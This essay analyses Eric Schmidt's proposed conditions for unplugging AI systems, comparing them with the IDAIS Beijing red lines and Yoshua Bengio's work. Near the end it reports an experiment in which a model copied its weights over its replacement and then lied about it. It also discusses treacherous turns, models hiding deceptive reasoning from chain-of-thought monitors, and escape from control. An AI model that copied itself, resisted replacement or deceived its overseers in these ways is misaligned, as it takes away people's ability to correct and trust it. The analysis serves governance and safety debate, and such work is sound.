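# Eric Schmidt's Red Lines for Unplugging AI Systems

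## What Schmidt has said about unplugging AI

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and investor who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Since 2024 he has said in talks and interviews that people should switch AI systems off, or at least think seriously about it, once the systems start doing certain things. He gave the fullest version at the TED conference in April 2025, where he named four: improving themselves in a way nobody can control, talking to each other in a language people cannot follow, getting direct access to weapons, and copying themselves without permission. He calls the response "unplugging", which he describes as a metaphor.

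Before joining Google, Schmidt worked at Bell Laboratories, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and Sun Microsystems and ran the software company Novell, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-Google Boss Says We Will Need To ‘Unplug’ AI*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hired him because they wanted an experienced executive to run the business while they did research, according to Confino (2024), *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*. He later chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, where he argued that the United States should make every effort to stay ahead of China. He wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, *The Age of AI* and *Genesis*. He accompanied Kissinger on his last visit to China and has since taken part in informal talks there about AI risk.

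Schmidt also has a financial interest in the outcome. He owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, Fore (2026) values that stake at about $20 billion if the company goes public at its target price. Gizmodo pointed out that he also had an AI defence start-up to promote when he gave his best-known interview on unplugging, in December 2024. It isn't obvious which way these interests would bias him. A rule that actually switched off the most advanced systems would presumably cost him a lot of money.

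### The terms

A red line is a condition that triggers a fixed response, which here is switching the system off. Schmidt uses looser terms ("limit", "criteria", "points"), and a criterion that only prompts a discussion is not a red line in this sense.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers or other programs. Developers can chain agents together so that they pass messages to one another, typically in plain English. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its own weights to computers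 its developer does not control. Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which people or other programs can read.

Recursive self-improvement, the term Schmidt uses most, normally means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with less and less human direction. It is no longer only a thought experiment. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research.

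### 2023 and 2024

In the earliest of his remarks, Schmidt worried that AI might reach weapons systems, but none of the accounts cited here has him suggesting that anyone switch anything off. He was speaking with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, at its AI+ Summit in Washington on 28 November 2023. He said the guardrails that companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control capabilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years; the Lifeboat Foundation's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2023) reposts the opening of Axios's story. Futurism quotes him as describing the worst case as the point where a computer "can start to make its own decisions to do things" and might reach weapons systems. In OODA Loop's account, the computer discovers the weapons for itself. Axios (2023) reported that he urged governments to set up an international body of experts,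 modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to advise world leaders.

By May 2024, Schmidt had spoken about unplugging AI in a Harvard talk titled "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead", in blunter terms than he later used on television. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, posted a passage from around the 1:11:00 mark of the recording, with cuts. In it Schmidt offers to "parrot" a speech by "Sam" at OpenAI, presumably its chief executive Sam Altman. As Schmidt relays it, AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas) will arrive within a few years. Some years after that, computers will start talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence will rise very rapidly. Schmidt responds, "We're going to unplug them all."

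He then gives an example of how it might go wrong. An ill-intentioned person tells a computer to learn everything. It learns French, science and politics, and at some point it learns that it runs on electricity, decides it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. He says most people in the industry who have thought about this expect "a very serious regulatory response" once recursive self-improvement begins. In the Harvard passage, then, Schmidt predicts two responses, unplugging machines that talk among themselves while growing rapidly more intelligent and regulating self-improvement, but he doesn't yet recommend either.

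Schmidt was more tentative in his interview with Nathan Gardels the same year, published in Noema magazine as *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. He said that some people believe agents will develop their own language, and that this is when "we won't understand what the models are doing." He raised unplugging only as a question: "Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" He then said that it becomes a real problem when agents communicate and act in ways humans do not understand: "That's the limit, in my view." He expected this to happen "within five years, not 10".

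Gardels returned to the subject and asked how and when one pulls the plug, and whether regulation shouldn't come earlier. Schmidt did not say how or when. He talked instead about the safety institutes that governments had set up, and about well-run Western companies that have reason to fear lawsuits. Recursive self-improvement and weapons came up later, when the conversation turned to China, but not as reasons to pull the plug. Schmidt counted self-improvement among the long-term threats that "we're not ready to talk to anybody about because we don't understand them". He also wanted to avoid a runaway agent in China getting hold of a weapon and launching it because it thought it was playing a game.

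Schmidt spoke by video link from the United States to the Sydney Dialogue, a conference that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute runs. He said that AI systems were very smart but "still under our control", and added, "My advice is, when they're doing their own thing, we unplug them." ChannelNews, which takes the quotation from the *Australian Financial Review*, says he spoke on a Monday but doesn't give the date. This is the vaguest of his formulations, because an agent that books a flight without asking at each step is in some sense doing its own thing.

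On 24 November 2024, Schmidt told Fareed Zakaria on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024) that "when the program can rewrite itself" it will improve much faster than humans can evolve. He said a system could begin to set its own objectives, and raised the possibility that AI might deceive its human monitors or make copies of itself. For the time being, though, he said "humans control these things." The quotations are as reported by MRC Free Speech America (2024), a partisan site.

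Schmidt made his best-known statement about unplugging AI three weeks later, in an interview with George Stephanopoulos on ABC's *This Week* on 15 December 2024. The interview lasts under six and a half minutes. ABC News titled its page for it *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024), which suggests that the network considered China the main news. Other outlets focused on his remark about unplugging AI, beginning the same day with Axios' *Ex-Google CEO warns there's a time to consider "unplugging" AI systems* (2024).

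Stephanopoulos had read out a line from *Genesis* about machines that will soon be able to find their own objectives. Schmidt answered that computers would shortly be running on their own and deciding what they want to do. He described a progression from agents to more powerful goals, until someone tells the computer to learn everything and do everything, which he called "a dangerous point". He added, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system could counter the attempt. "In theory," Schmidt replied, "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug, metaphorically." His reply tells people to be ready but doesn't say whether the system could stop them.

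### TED and the rest of 2025

*The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), a blog's repost of TED's video description, dates the recording to 11 April 2025. TED has released the conversation, including as the TED Talks Daily podcast episode *The AI revolution is underhyped*. The wording here follows Coconote's unofficial transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, so small words may be wrong.

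The interviewer, the technologist Bilawal Sidhu, asked about a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that laboratories halt work on agents that act autonomously. Schmidt asked the audience to imagine that each of them was an agent, taking in English and putting out English, until one decided it would be more efficient to drop human language and invent a computer language. On what the people watching should do, he said, "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" They would no longer know what the agents were doing, and it might be "something really bad or really amazing". By this reasoning, losing the ability to follow the agents is enough to justify unplugging them, whether or not any harm has occurred.

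Schmidt then described "a set of criteria that the industry believes are points" at which one would want, metaphorically, to unplug a system. One is recursive self-improvement "which you can't control". He explained the term as the case "where the computer is off learning, and you don't know what it's learning". Another is "direct access to weapons". The last is when computer systems "decide to exfiltrate themselves, to reproduce themselves without our permission". He closed with "there's a set of such things", which leaves the list open.

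An article that The Indian Sun promoted on 7 July 2025 ends with Schmidt's warning that when agents begin speaking a language people can't understand, people should "unplug them", because "You won't know what they're doing." The article attributes this to a "recent discussion" and gives no date or venue. The discussion probably took place in late 2024, around the time of the ABC interview, because the article has Schmidt citing ChatGPT's user numbers "just two years after launch", and ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The remark is therefore weak evidence for anything he thought after TED.

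Schmidt sounded much less certain in his next datable statement, made at a Harvard Kennedy School forum on 1 December 2025 and covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He described recursive self-improvement as "when it's learning on its own" and said "This is not true today," but he expected it within four years. At some stage, he said, "Somebody's going to have to raise their hand" and say that things have gone too far. He added, "It is not agreed to where that point is."

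### 2026

Schmidt often talked about AI in 2026, but mostly about subjects other than unplugging it. In May he told graduates at the University of Arizona to get on the "rocket ship", and some of them booed. In October he told Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, that a company of 10,000 people probably has a couple of thousand it doesn't need. Fore's article covers both occasions and doesn't report him mentioning unplugging at either. In November TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* quoted his complaint that the industry does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits".

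One apparent exception, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), almost certainly repeats an old remark. The story, dated 21 September on a Bosnian news site, opens with the words "Isključite je" ("Switch it off") as Schmidt's direct answer to a question about AI so advanced that people could no longer understand what it was doing. The opening names no interview, venue or date. The remark is probably not the one he made on ABC, where his condition was self-improvement. His condition was systems that people cannot understand in the Noema and TED conversations and in the recording behind the Indian Sun article. The recording is the closest match in wording.

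Schmidt also did a podcast with the investment firm Blackstone in October. Hohmann reports in *Why are tech oligarchs silently prepping for ‘AI apocalypse’?* that Schmidt said AI systems are learning to improve themselves and that Silicon Valley insiders think superintelligence could arrive within two years. Hohmann's blog is openly hostile to Schmidt, and the only remedy it attributes to him is "more government oversight".

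The clips from late November matter more, if they are genuine. Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, reproduces a 29 November post on X that quotes Schmidt as saying that the gains from recursive self-improvement are "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and "It's occurring now, this month." The post doesn't name the venue or interviewer, and its text breaks off mid-sentence. News searches have not turned up the original recording. Schmidt does not call for unplugging anything in the posted text, and without the recording nobody can say whether he did so elsewhere in the conversation.

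If the quotation is accurate, Schmidt said that self-improvement was happening almost exactly a year after he had said it was "not true today". That would meet the standard he gave ABC for thinking seriously about unplugging. It may not meet the standard he gave at TED, because he reportedly says that he can't keep up with the speed, but doesn't say that anyone has lost control.

### How the wording shifts

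The table compares Schmidt's statements with the four red lines. "Unplug" means he linked that condition to switching AI off. "Danger" means he raised the condition as a worry but did not link it to switching AI off. A dash means the accounts of that occasion do not mention the condition.

| Date and venue | Self-improvement | Unintelligible communication | Weapons | Self-copying | His words on the response |
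|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Nov 2023, Axios summit | – | – | danger | – | guardrails "aren't enough" |
| By May 2024, Harvard talk | danger | unplug | – | – | "We're going to unplug them all" |
| 2024, Noema | danger | unplug, as a question | danger | – | "That's the limit, in my view" |
| Undated, Sydney Dialogue | – | – | – | – | "when they're doing their own thing, we unplug them" |
| 24 Nov 2024, CNN | danger | – | – | danger | "humans control these things" |
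| 15 Dec 2024, ABC | unplug, after serious thought | – | – | – | "seriously think about unplugging it" |
| 11 Apr 2025, TED | unplug, if beyond control | unplug | unplug | unplug | "The correct answer is unplug you" |
| Published July 2025, probably late 2024, Indian Sun | – | unplug | – | – | "unplug them" |
| 1 Dec 2025, Harvard Kennedy School | danger | – | – | – | "Somebody's going to have to raise their hand" |
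| Late Nov 2026, reposted clips | "occurring now" | – | – | – | none in the posted text |

Schmidt's wording varies fairly consistently with the kind of risk he is describing. When machines do things people can't follow, he tends to say flatly that they should be unplugged, though in Noema he phrased it as a question. On self-improvement he suggests something softer, such as regulation, serious thought or a raised hand. I don't think his position hardened between December 2024, when he said "seriously think about unplugging", and four months later, when he said "the correct answer is unplug you". The first phrase is about self-improvement and the second is about agents with a private language, and his bluntest sentence, from Harvard, came before both.

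On ABC, Schmidt's condition was that a system "can self-improve". He softened it at TED, where the self-improvement had to be of a kind "which you can't control". A company whose AI systems do most of its AI research, but whose staff can still halt the work at any time, has crossed the ABC line but not the TED one. Given how much effort now goes into automating AI research, that qualifier determines whether the line has already been crossed.

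His explanations of the term also vary, so they don't settle the matter. On CNN he described a program that "can rewrite itself", which is close to the usual meaning. At the Kennedy School he described a computer "learning on its own", which is much broader, because a system could learn unsupervised for weeks without changing its own design. The TED version adds that people don't know what the system is learning, which is different from being unable to stop it.

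Schmidt presented the limit as his own opinion in Noema ("in my view") and in Sydney ("my advice"). At TED he attributed the criteria to the industry ("the industry believes"), but named no company or document. Less than eight months later, he told the Kennedy School audience that people have not agreed on the point at which to unplug AI. Both claims can be true if the industry agrees on which kinds of behaviour are alarming but not on how much of each is too much, in which case it has not yet drawn the red lines.

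Schmidt was already worried about AI systems gaining access to weapons and copying themselves before he spoke at TED, where he first gave these as reasons to unplug a system. He did not say what counts as "direct" access to weapons, or who would have to give a system permission to copy itself.

### Four questions for each line

All of these are spoken remarks, mostly quick answers to an interviewer, so it would be unfair to read them as draft legislation. But Schmidt offers them as points at which to act, and four questions bear on whether people could use them that way.

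1. Does the line have a definition? Two informed people looking at the same system should be able to agree on whether it has crossed. "Doing their own thing" fails at once. "Direct access to weapons" does better, until someone asks about a system that only recommends targets.

2. Can anyone measure it? A line can be perfectly clear on paper and still leave nobody able to check it. If the condition is that people don't know what a computer is learning, they need some way of finding out how much they don't know.

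3. Would the warning come in time? It has to arrive while switching off still works. Schmidt told ABC that if a company skipped its safety tests under competitive pressure, "we'll discover it after it occurs." For a system that has already copied itself elsewhere, that would be too late to pull one plug.

4. Is anyone bound to act? Some developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply, but a duty to add safeguards is not a duty to shut down. Schmidt's own sentences have "we", "you" and "somebody" as their subjects, and he has not said whose hand should be on the plug.

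## Schmidt's case for a conditional shut-off

Schmidt has never set out his reasoning in one place, but his interviews contain the parts of an argument for letting AI development run until a particular system gets out of hand, and then stopping that system. Put as strongly as his remarks allow, it has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits, so delay is costly.
2. A general halt would fail, because somebody in a competitive world market would carry on.
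3. People can watch and control most AI systems, so most of the danger comes from the few they can't.
4. Developers should therefore continue, and switch off a system once people can no longer watch or control it.

When he described the benefits at TED, he talked mostly about medicine and education. In Coconote's transcript he mentions a non-profit that hopes to identify within two years every target in the human body that a drug could act on, and a start-up that has "allegedly" found a way to cut the cost of late-stage drug trials by a factor of ten. He wants everyone to have a tutor in their own language and village health workers to have an AI assistant. He also cited a study that projects productivity growth of about 30% a year, though he said the projection depends on many assumptions and economists have no models for such growth.

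Some of these examples support Schmidt's case more than he seems to have noticed. A tutor or a doctor's assistant doesn't need to redesign itself or talk to other agents in a private code, and he said the technology for tutoring already works. So people could respect his red lines and still get much of what he promises. But these examples give no reason to develop AI right up to those lines. His case for doing that depends on more ambitious goals, such as new schools of scientific thought. He said those would require AI to spot a pattern in one field and apply it in another, which the systems of 2025 couldn't do.

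The second step in Schmidt's case was his reply to Yoshua Bengio's call for a halt to work on autonomous agents. He accepted Bengio's concerns but said that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work", and that the answer was to establish guardrails. Some people in the industry want countries to develop advanced AI jointly, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory in Switzerland. Schmidt had ruled this out four months earlier in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), an interview with Walter Isaacson. He said he had spent years hoping for collaboration with China, but that political tensions and the conflict over values now left "just no scenario" for a joint project.

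Schmidt mostly leaves the third step implicit. He told PBS that people make the decisions to train these systems, that companies examine them carefully afterwards, and that they are "under our control". If he is right, a conditional shut-off gives up only one system, perhaps just until engineers work out what went wrong, while a halt gives up a whole class of products. But a conditional shut-off requires somebody to notice when people start to lose control.

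### Watching the systems

Schmidt told the TED audience that being able to observe agents is "a core requirement". He also asked for provenance but did not define it. Provenance usually means a record of where something came from, which for an agent might include who built it and whose instructions it is following. To keep agents observable, developers would have to make them use a language people can read well before any unplugging, even where a private code would be faster.

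Schmidt doubts that people can monitor AI systems by themselves. He argued in Noema that testers can ask a model trained on new data all their old questions, but they won't think to ask about something it has discovered that nobody else knows. Its knowledge comes out only in response to prompts. He concluded that the industry will end up with "AI checking AI". He would have private companies do the verifying, at least in the West, because they can employ the right people and technology.

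Schmidt's point about unasked questions is a good one, but it also applies to the checking model. Testers who can't tell what a new model knows also can't be sure what the checking model will miss. Schmidt didn't say how verifiers would deal with this, who would pay them, or whether they could order a shutdown.

Schmidt relies on ordinary commercial pressure to make companies behave. As long as the developers are well-run Western companies with shareholders and exposure to lawsuits, he told Noema, "all that will be fine". He expects governments to regulate the leading Western firms tightly as their models improve, but worries that everyone else will escape regulation. Open-weight models worry him most here, because they spread immediately to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. He proposes building guardrails into those models through reinforcement learning from human feedback,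 which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. He wants developers to tune this so that "evil people" can't undo the guardrails, but he didn't say what would stop someone who has downloaded the weights from training the model further.

Lawsuits also come after the harm. On PBS, Schmidt accepted that AI companies will make mistakes and cause "some initial harm", and said the secret is to make sure it doesn't happen again. At Google, he said, the rule was to fix by noon anything that went wrong in the morning. That approach is sensible for consumer products, which he was discussing, but it fits the red lines badly because a developer may not get a second chance to fix a system that has copied itself to somebody else's computers.

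In the Harvard talk Nikola quoted, Schmidt said most people in the industry expect a "very serious regulatory response" once recursive self-improvement begins. In December 2024 he told PBS that the incoming Trump administration would probably start with no regulation, followed by a major project on AI and national security. Both predictions could come true if governments leave AI alone until an emergency, but officials would then be devising their response after the emergency had happened.

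Isaacson also asked Schmidt whether AI systems should have kill switches and when people would use them. "We're going to have them," Schmidt said. His example was a red button in every American home that disconnects the house from the internet, in case an adversary has taken over the network and is using it to attack. Such a button might protect the household, but the attacking system would keep running. He didn't give a situation in which a developer should switch off its own model.

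### Proposals for the United States and China

One of Schmidt's most concrete proposals, made in Noema, is a "no-surprise rule" between the two countries he thinks matter most. Each would have to tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier. He compared this to the way nuclear powers track and acknowledge one another's ballistic missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

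The rule requires notice and gives neither side a right to object. Schmidt probably kept it modest deliberately, because he expects treaties with China to be very difficult. He said his own informal talks there had not yet put an actionable proposal before either side.

The missile comparison has a weakness, though. Other countries can detect a launch even if nobody announces it, but a training run takes place inside a data centre, so a rival would find it much harder to detect an unannounced one.

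Schmidt's own TED talk suggests another difficulty. He imagined a country six months behind in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, that tries to steal the leader's code, then to tamper with its model, and finally considers bombing its data centre. The same fear underlies MAIM, the proposal that states deter one another by threatening such sabotage. An honest announcement of a breakthrough run would tell that country when to strike, so the rule might alarm a rival that feared losing the race, even though it would calm one that feared an accident.

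He also proposed safety agreements for powerful training runs, modelled on biosafety levels 1 to 4, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. He didn't say what would put an AI model at a given level. The biosafety system also doesn't lead naturally to a shut-off, because level 4 laboratories exist so that scientists can keep working on the most dangerous pathogens.

His prediction about military computers raises the same problem. He suspects that the United States and China will eventually have a small number of extremely powerful, nuclear-powered computers with "the capability for autonomous invention", kept on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns. Weaker systems would be widely available. He said this arrangement made sense to him. But a computer that invents things by itself is close to the kind of system he elsewhere proposes to unplug, and in this prediction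 the state keeps it running.

The two ideas can be reconciled. The guards may be there partly to ensure that people can still unplug the system, with the red lines applying only if it gets past the guards. Or private companies might have to stop at a point where governments could continue. Schmidt hasn't said which he means, and a Chinese official would want to know before agreeing to either.

### Who should decide

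Schmidt has said for years that technologists like him shouldn't make these decisions alone. On PBS he attributed the view to Kissinger and cited social media as evidence. The companies that built it, including his own, failed to foresee the harm to young people and politics, and he thinks non-technical colleagues might have foreseen it. On ABC two days later, as Confino reported, he said that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions" and that government has a role.

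In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, an interview about *The Age of AI*, Schmidt recalled Kissinger's account of how physicists worked with historians, social scientists and economists in the 1950s to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. He wanted a similar effort for AI "before something bad happens". He conceded that getting people other than computer scientists into a room was the only solution the book could offer.

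Such a group could usefully agree in advance on what counts as crossing a line, but it would be poorly suited to deciding within hours whether a particular system had crossed one. Schmidt has reason to care about speed, because in the same interview he worried that AI would leave too little time to deliberate over an attack. A company's engineers would probably see the warning signs first, and he hasn't said whether they should act at once or wait for someone with more authority.

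### The Beijing red lines

A year before Schmidt spoke at TED, a group of scientists published a list of red lines that partly overlaps with his. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award. On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

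The table sets the five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) beside Schmidt's four. Both lists are open-ended.

| Condition | Schmidt at TED | Beijing statement | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | recursive self-improvement "which you can't control" | no improving itself, or creating equally or more able systems, without explicit human approval and assistance | close |
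| Self-copying | reproducing itself "without our permission" | no copying itself without explicit human approval and assistance | close |
| Private language | agents drop human language | – | Schmidt only |
| Weapons | direct access to weapons | no substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction; no violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | different risk |
| Power seeking | – | no actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Beijing only |
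| Cyberattacks | – | no ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Beijing only |
| Deception | – | no ability to consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other lines | Beijing only |

Even the close matches differ in important ways. The scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without approval, so a system that could do so but never had would already violate their rule. Schmidt's condition is that systems "decide to" copy themselves. Approval is also easier to check than control. A company can check whether it has a record of somebody approving an AI-designed successor, but its staff could argue for months about whether they still control the process.

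Schmidt worries about AI systems that can fire weapons, while the scientists' list addresses people using AI to build them. Experts at a 2025 meeting in Athens also raised lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation as one of seven areas for red lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The report cautions that its specific red lines don't represent full consensus.

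Only Schmidt draws a red line at private languages. The closest red line in the Beijing statement is deception, but agents could use a code that people can't read without misleading anyone about what they can do, and a system could deceive people in perfect English.

Schmidt's example from Harvard, the computer that hacks into a hospital for electricity, also fits the Beijing list better than his own TED list. Under the Beijing list, the hack would count as power seeking, and also as a prohibited cyberattack if it did serious damage. Under Schmidt's list, the computer would cross a line only if it had also escaped control while improving itself.

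The two lists also differ in purpose, since the scientists want to keep systems from ever crossing the lines, while Schmidt's lines apply once a system has done something alarming. The scientists ask governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to world markets depend on rules that pass an international audit. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeats that demand. Registration is supposed to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which could include a shutdown, but the Beijing statement does not require a system to be switched off if it crosses a line.

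### Does the industry share the list?

Schmidt said at TED that "the industry believes" in his criteria. The Beijing statement is weak evidence for this, because its organisers name mostly academics and governance experts as participants. The World Economic Forum (2025), whose members include many large companies, published a similar idea the month before TED. Its examples of behaviour that red lines should rule out were unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction. Of these, only self-replication is on Schmidt's list.

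Company leaders have since partly supported Schmidt on self-improvement. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead. At the end of that month, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

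These proposals would ration or pace the approach to superintelligence, but neither commits anyone to switch off a system that has already crossed a line. Booth found Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate AI research, which they would hardly do if they regarded self-improvement in itself as a reason to unplug. If they share Schmidt's first line at all, it must be in the softer TED wording. His claim holds up as a description of what worries people in the industry, at least on self-improvement, but there is very little evidence that companies have agreed when to unplug.

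### Winning the race and stopping at the line

On 13 December 2024 Schmidt told PBS that America should allow innovation to happen "as quickly as we can" during this critical time, and added, "let's make sure we win". Two days later he told ABC that people should think seriously about unplugging a system that can self-improve. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* stated in its opening sentence both that the United States must win and that people must control the technology. These goals are easy to combine until the leader reaches a red line, when, by Schmidt's own account of the race, it has strong reasons to carry on.

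Schmidt explained at TED that the race depends much more on the slope, meaning how fast each competitor improves, than on the size of the current lead. In his account, a company that builds a million AI programmers improves faster, its slope steepens as it nears superintelligence, and a rival six months behind never catches up. Because self-improvement steepens the slope, his first red line falls where stopping would set a company back the most. His objection to Bengio applies there too, since the market is no less competitive at the line than before it.

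Whether a red line is worth having depends heavily on how likely the rival is to carry on. Suppose the rival's system would be as dangerous as the leader's. If the rival is 90% likely to carry on, stopping removes only a tenth of the danger and leaves the leader with a 90% chance of being overtaken, so the red line is close to pointless. If the rival is only 10% likely to carry on, the red line is sensible, because stopping removes nine-tenths of the danger and leaves the leader with a 10% chance of being overtaken.

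A long lead would help, because the leader could stop for a few months, investigate and still be ahead. In Noema, Schmidt put China about two years behind. On PBS, he said he had been wrong and that Chinese models had come very close to the best American ones. In October 2026, he said that AI development cycles leave companies little time to adjust before competitors release newer models, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing*. He counts on shareholders and lawsuits for restraint, but these mainly affect Western firms, so they would tend to slow the side he wants to win.

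Schmidt hasn't answered this objection directly in any of these interviews. He came closest in Noema, where he said that agreement on safety "must be mutual" and argued that China has its own reasons to worry, including AI systems that produce what its censors forbid. Stopping would make sense for both governments if each believed the other would stop. But he also thinks treaties are very difficult and joint development is out of the question. Under his no-surprise rule, each side would learn that the other was training something new, but neither would be committed to stopping.

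Schmidt has a better defence, which he came close to making at TED when he said, while discussing military AI, that systems outside human control are "a line we can't cross". A country that builds a system it can't control hasn't won the race in any useful sense, since the system may well harm its builders first. On this view, winning means having the most powerful AI that people can still control, which requires stopping at that line.

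That defence works when the loss of control is obvious, but it is much weaker when a company's engineers are, say, 60% sure they could still halt the system and a competitor is two months behind. The managers would have a strong incentive to decide they were still in control, and Schmidt's wording leaves that decision to them.

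## The case for stopping before the lines are reached

Many of Schmidt's critics agree that the things he describes are dangerous but object to his timing. They argue that developers should stop before building a system that improves itself beyond control, because by then people may no longer be able to switch it off.

Some readers made this objection to the Harvard passage that Nikola posted. One reader understood Schmidt's plan as waiting until the world is one breakthrough away from an uncontrolled takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability that feeds on itself, and then trying to legislate during it. That is slightly unfair, because Schmidt was making a prediction, and a "regulatory response" need not mean a new law. But he did predict that the response would come after self-improvement had begun. Another reader parodied the passage by replacing the computers with fires that would join up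 and grow much hotter within hours, at which point people would simply put them all out.

A third reader listed the assumptions behind "unplug them all". People have to be able to reach and disconnect every computer involved. Before self-improvement starts, they need a way to communicate that no AI system can interfere with or use to impersonate them. They have to agree that unplugging is right, even though the order might be fake, and go through with it even if hospitals, transport and banks depend on the same computers. They need to know how capable the systems have become, although a system clever enough to redesign itself could hide some of its abilities. And every government and large company has to let them see what it is running.

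These points are strongest against the Harvard wording, in which people unplug all the computers at once. At TED, Schmidt talked about unplugging "it". If a single system runs in one company's data centre, that company can act without worldwide agreement. But its managers could still hesitate because of the hospitals, and the system could mislead them about what it can do.

### Bengio's alternative to agents

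Bengio spoke at TED on 8 April 2025, three days before Schmidt's recording. He said he was most worried about the growing agency of AI systems, meaning their ability to plan and act on goals (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). He cited a study which found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months. He also described an experiment in which a system read that a new version would replace it, then planned in its chain of thought to put its own code and weights in the new version's place.

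Two weeks later, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio said that the system had carried out the plan, then played dumb and lied when the human trainer asked what had happened. He credited the experiment to Apollo, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and stressed that nothing really escapes in controlled experiments like this.

The experiment partly supports Schmidt, because the system tried to copy itself without permission and people noticed. But they saw its plan only because they could read its chain of thought, and Bengio warned that models can learn to keep deceptive thoughts out of that text.

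*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why an AI system might hide its intentions. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal after someone switches it off. While it is weaker than the people around it, its best strategy is to behave well and wait until it can win. Researchers call the moment when it stops pretending a "treacherous turn". A rule to unplug systems only after they behave alarmingly would therefore catch this kind of system later than any other.

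They also describe a case that supports Schmidt. A system that learns it is about to be replaced might act early, without knowing whether its plan will work. Failed attempts would give people the warning Schmidt is counting on. Developers could even stage a fake replacement to provoke such an attempt, though only with extreme care. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to rely on a warning, since one may never come, but it doesn't show that there won't be one.

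In their paper, Bengio and his colleagues attach a condition to the halt that Sidhu described at TED. They write that people must either choose not to build superintelligent agents or "find a way to make them safe by design before building them". They base this on the precautionary principle, under which people should establish that an experiment is safe before running it if it could do extreme harm and nobody knows how likely that is. A developer would therefore have to demonstrate safety before starting, whereas Schmidt's rule lets a developer carry on until something goes wrong.

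Bengio's alternative to agents is "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without trying to change it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to account for the data, with a second part that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability with each answer. Bengio compares today's AI training to training an actor, who learns to imitate and please people, and says he would rather train a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say.

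Suppose a job candidate says "I agree with you". Today's models learn to produce such sentences. A Scientist AI would record only that the candidate said it, then weigh possible explanations, including that the candidate wants the job. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio described a "truthification pipeline" that marks verified facts in the training data differently from people's claims. The aim is to let people ask what the system believes rather than what a person would say.

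In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio describes using a Scientist AI to check agents. The Scientist AI estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action before it happens if the risk is above a threshold that people have set. Schmidt also wants "AI checking AI", so the two men are closer than their exchange at TED suggested. But Bengio insists that the checker should not be an agent, since a checker with its own goals might deceive the people relying on it.

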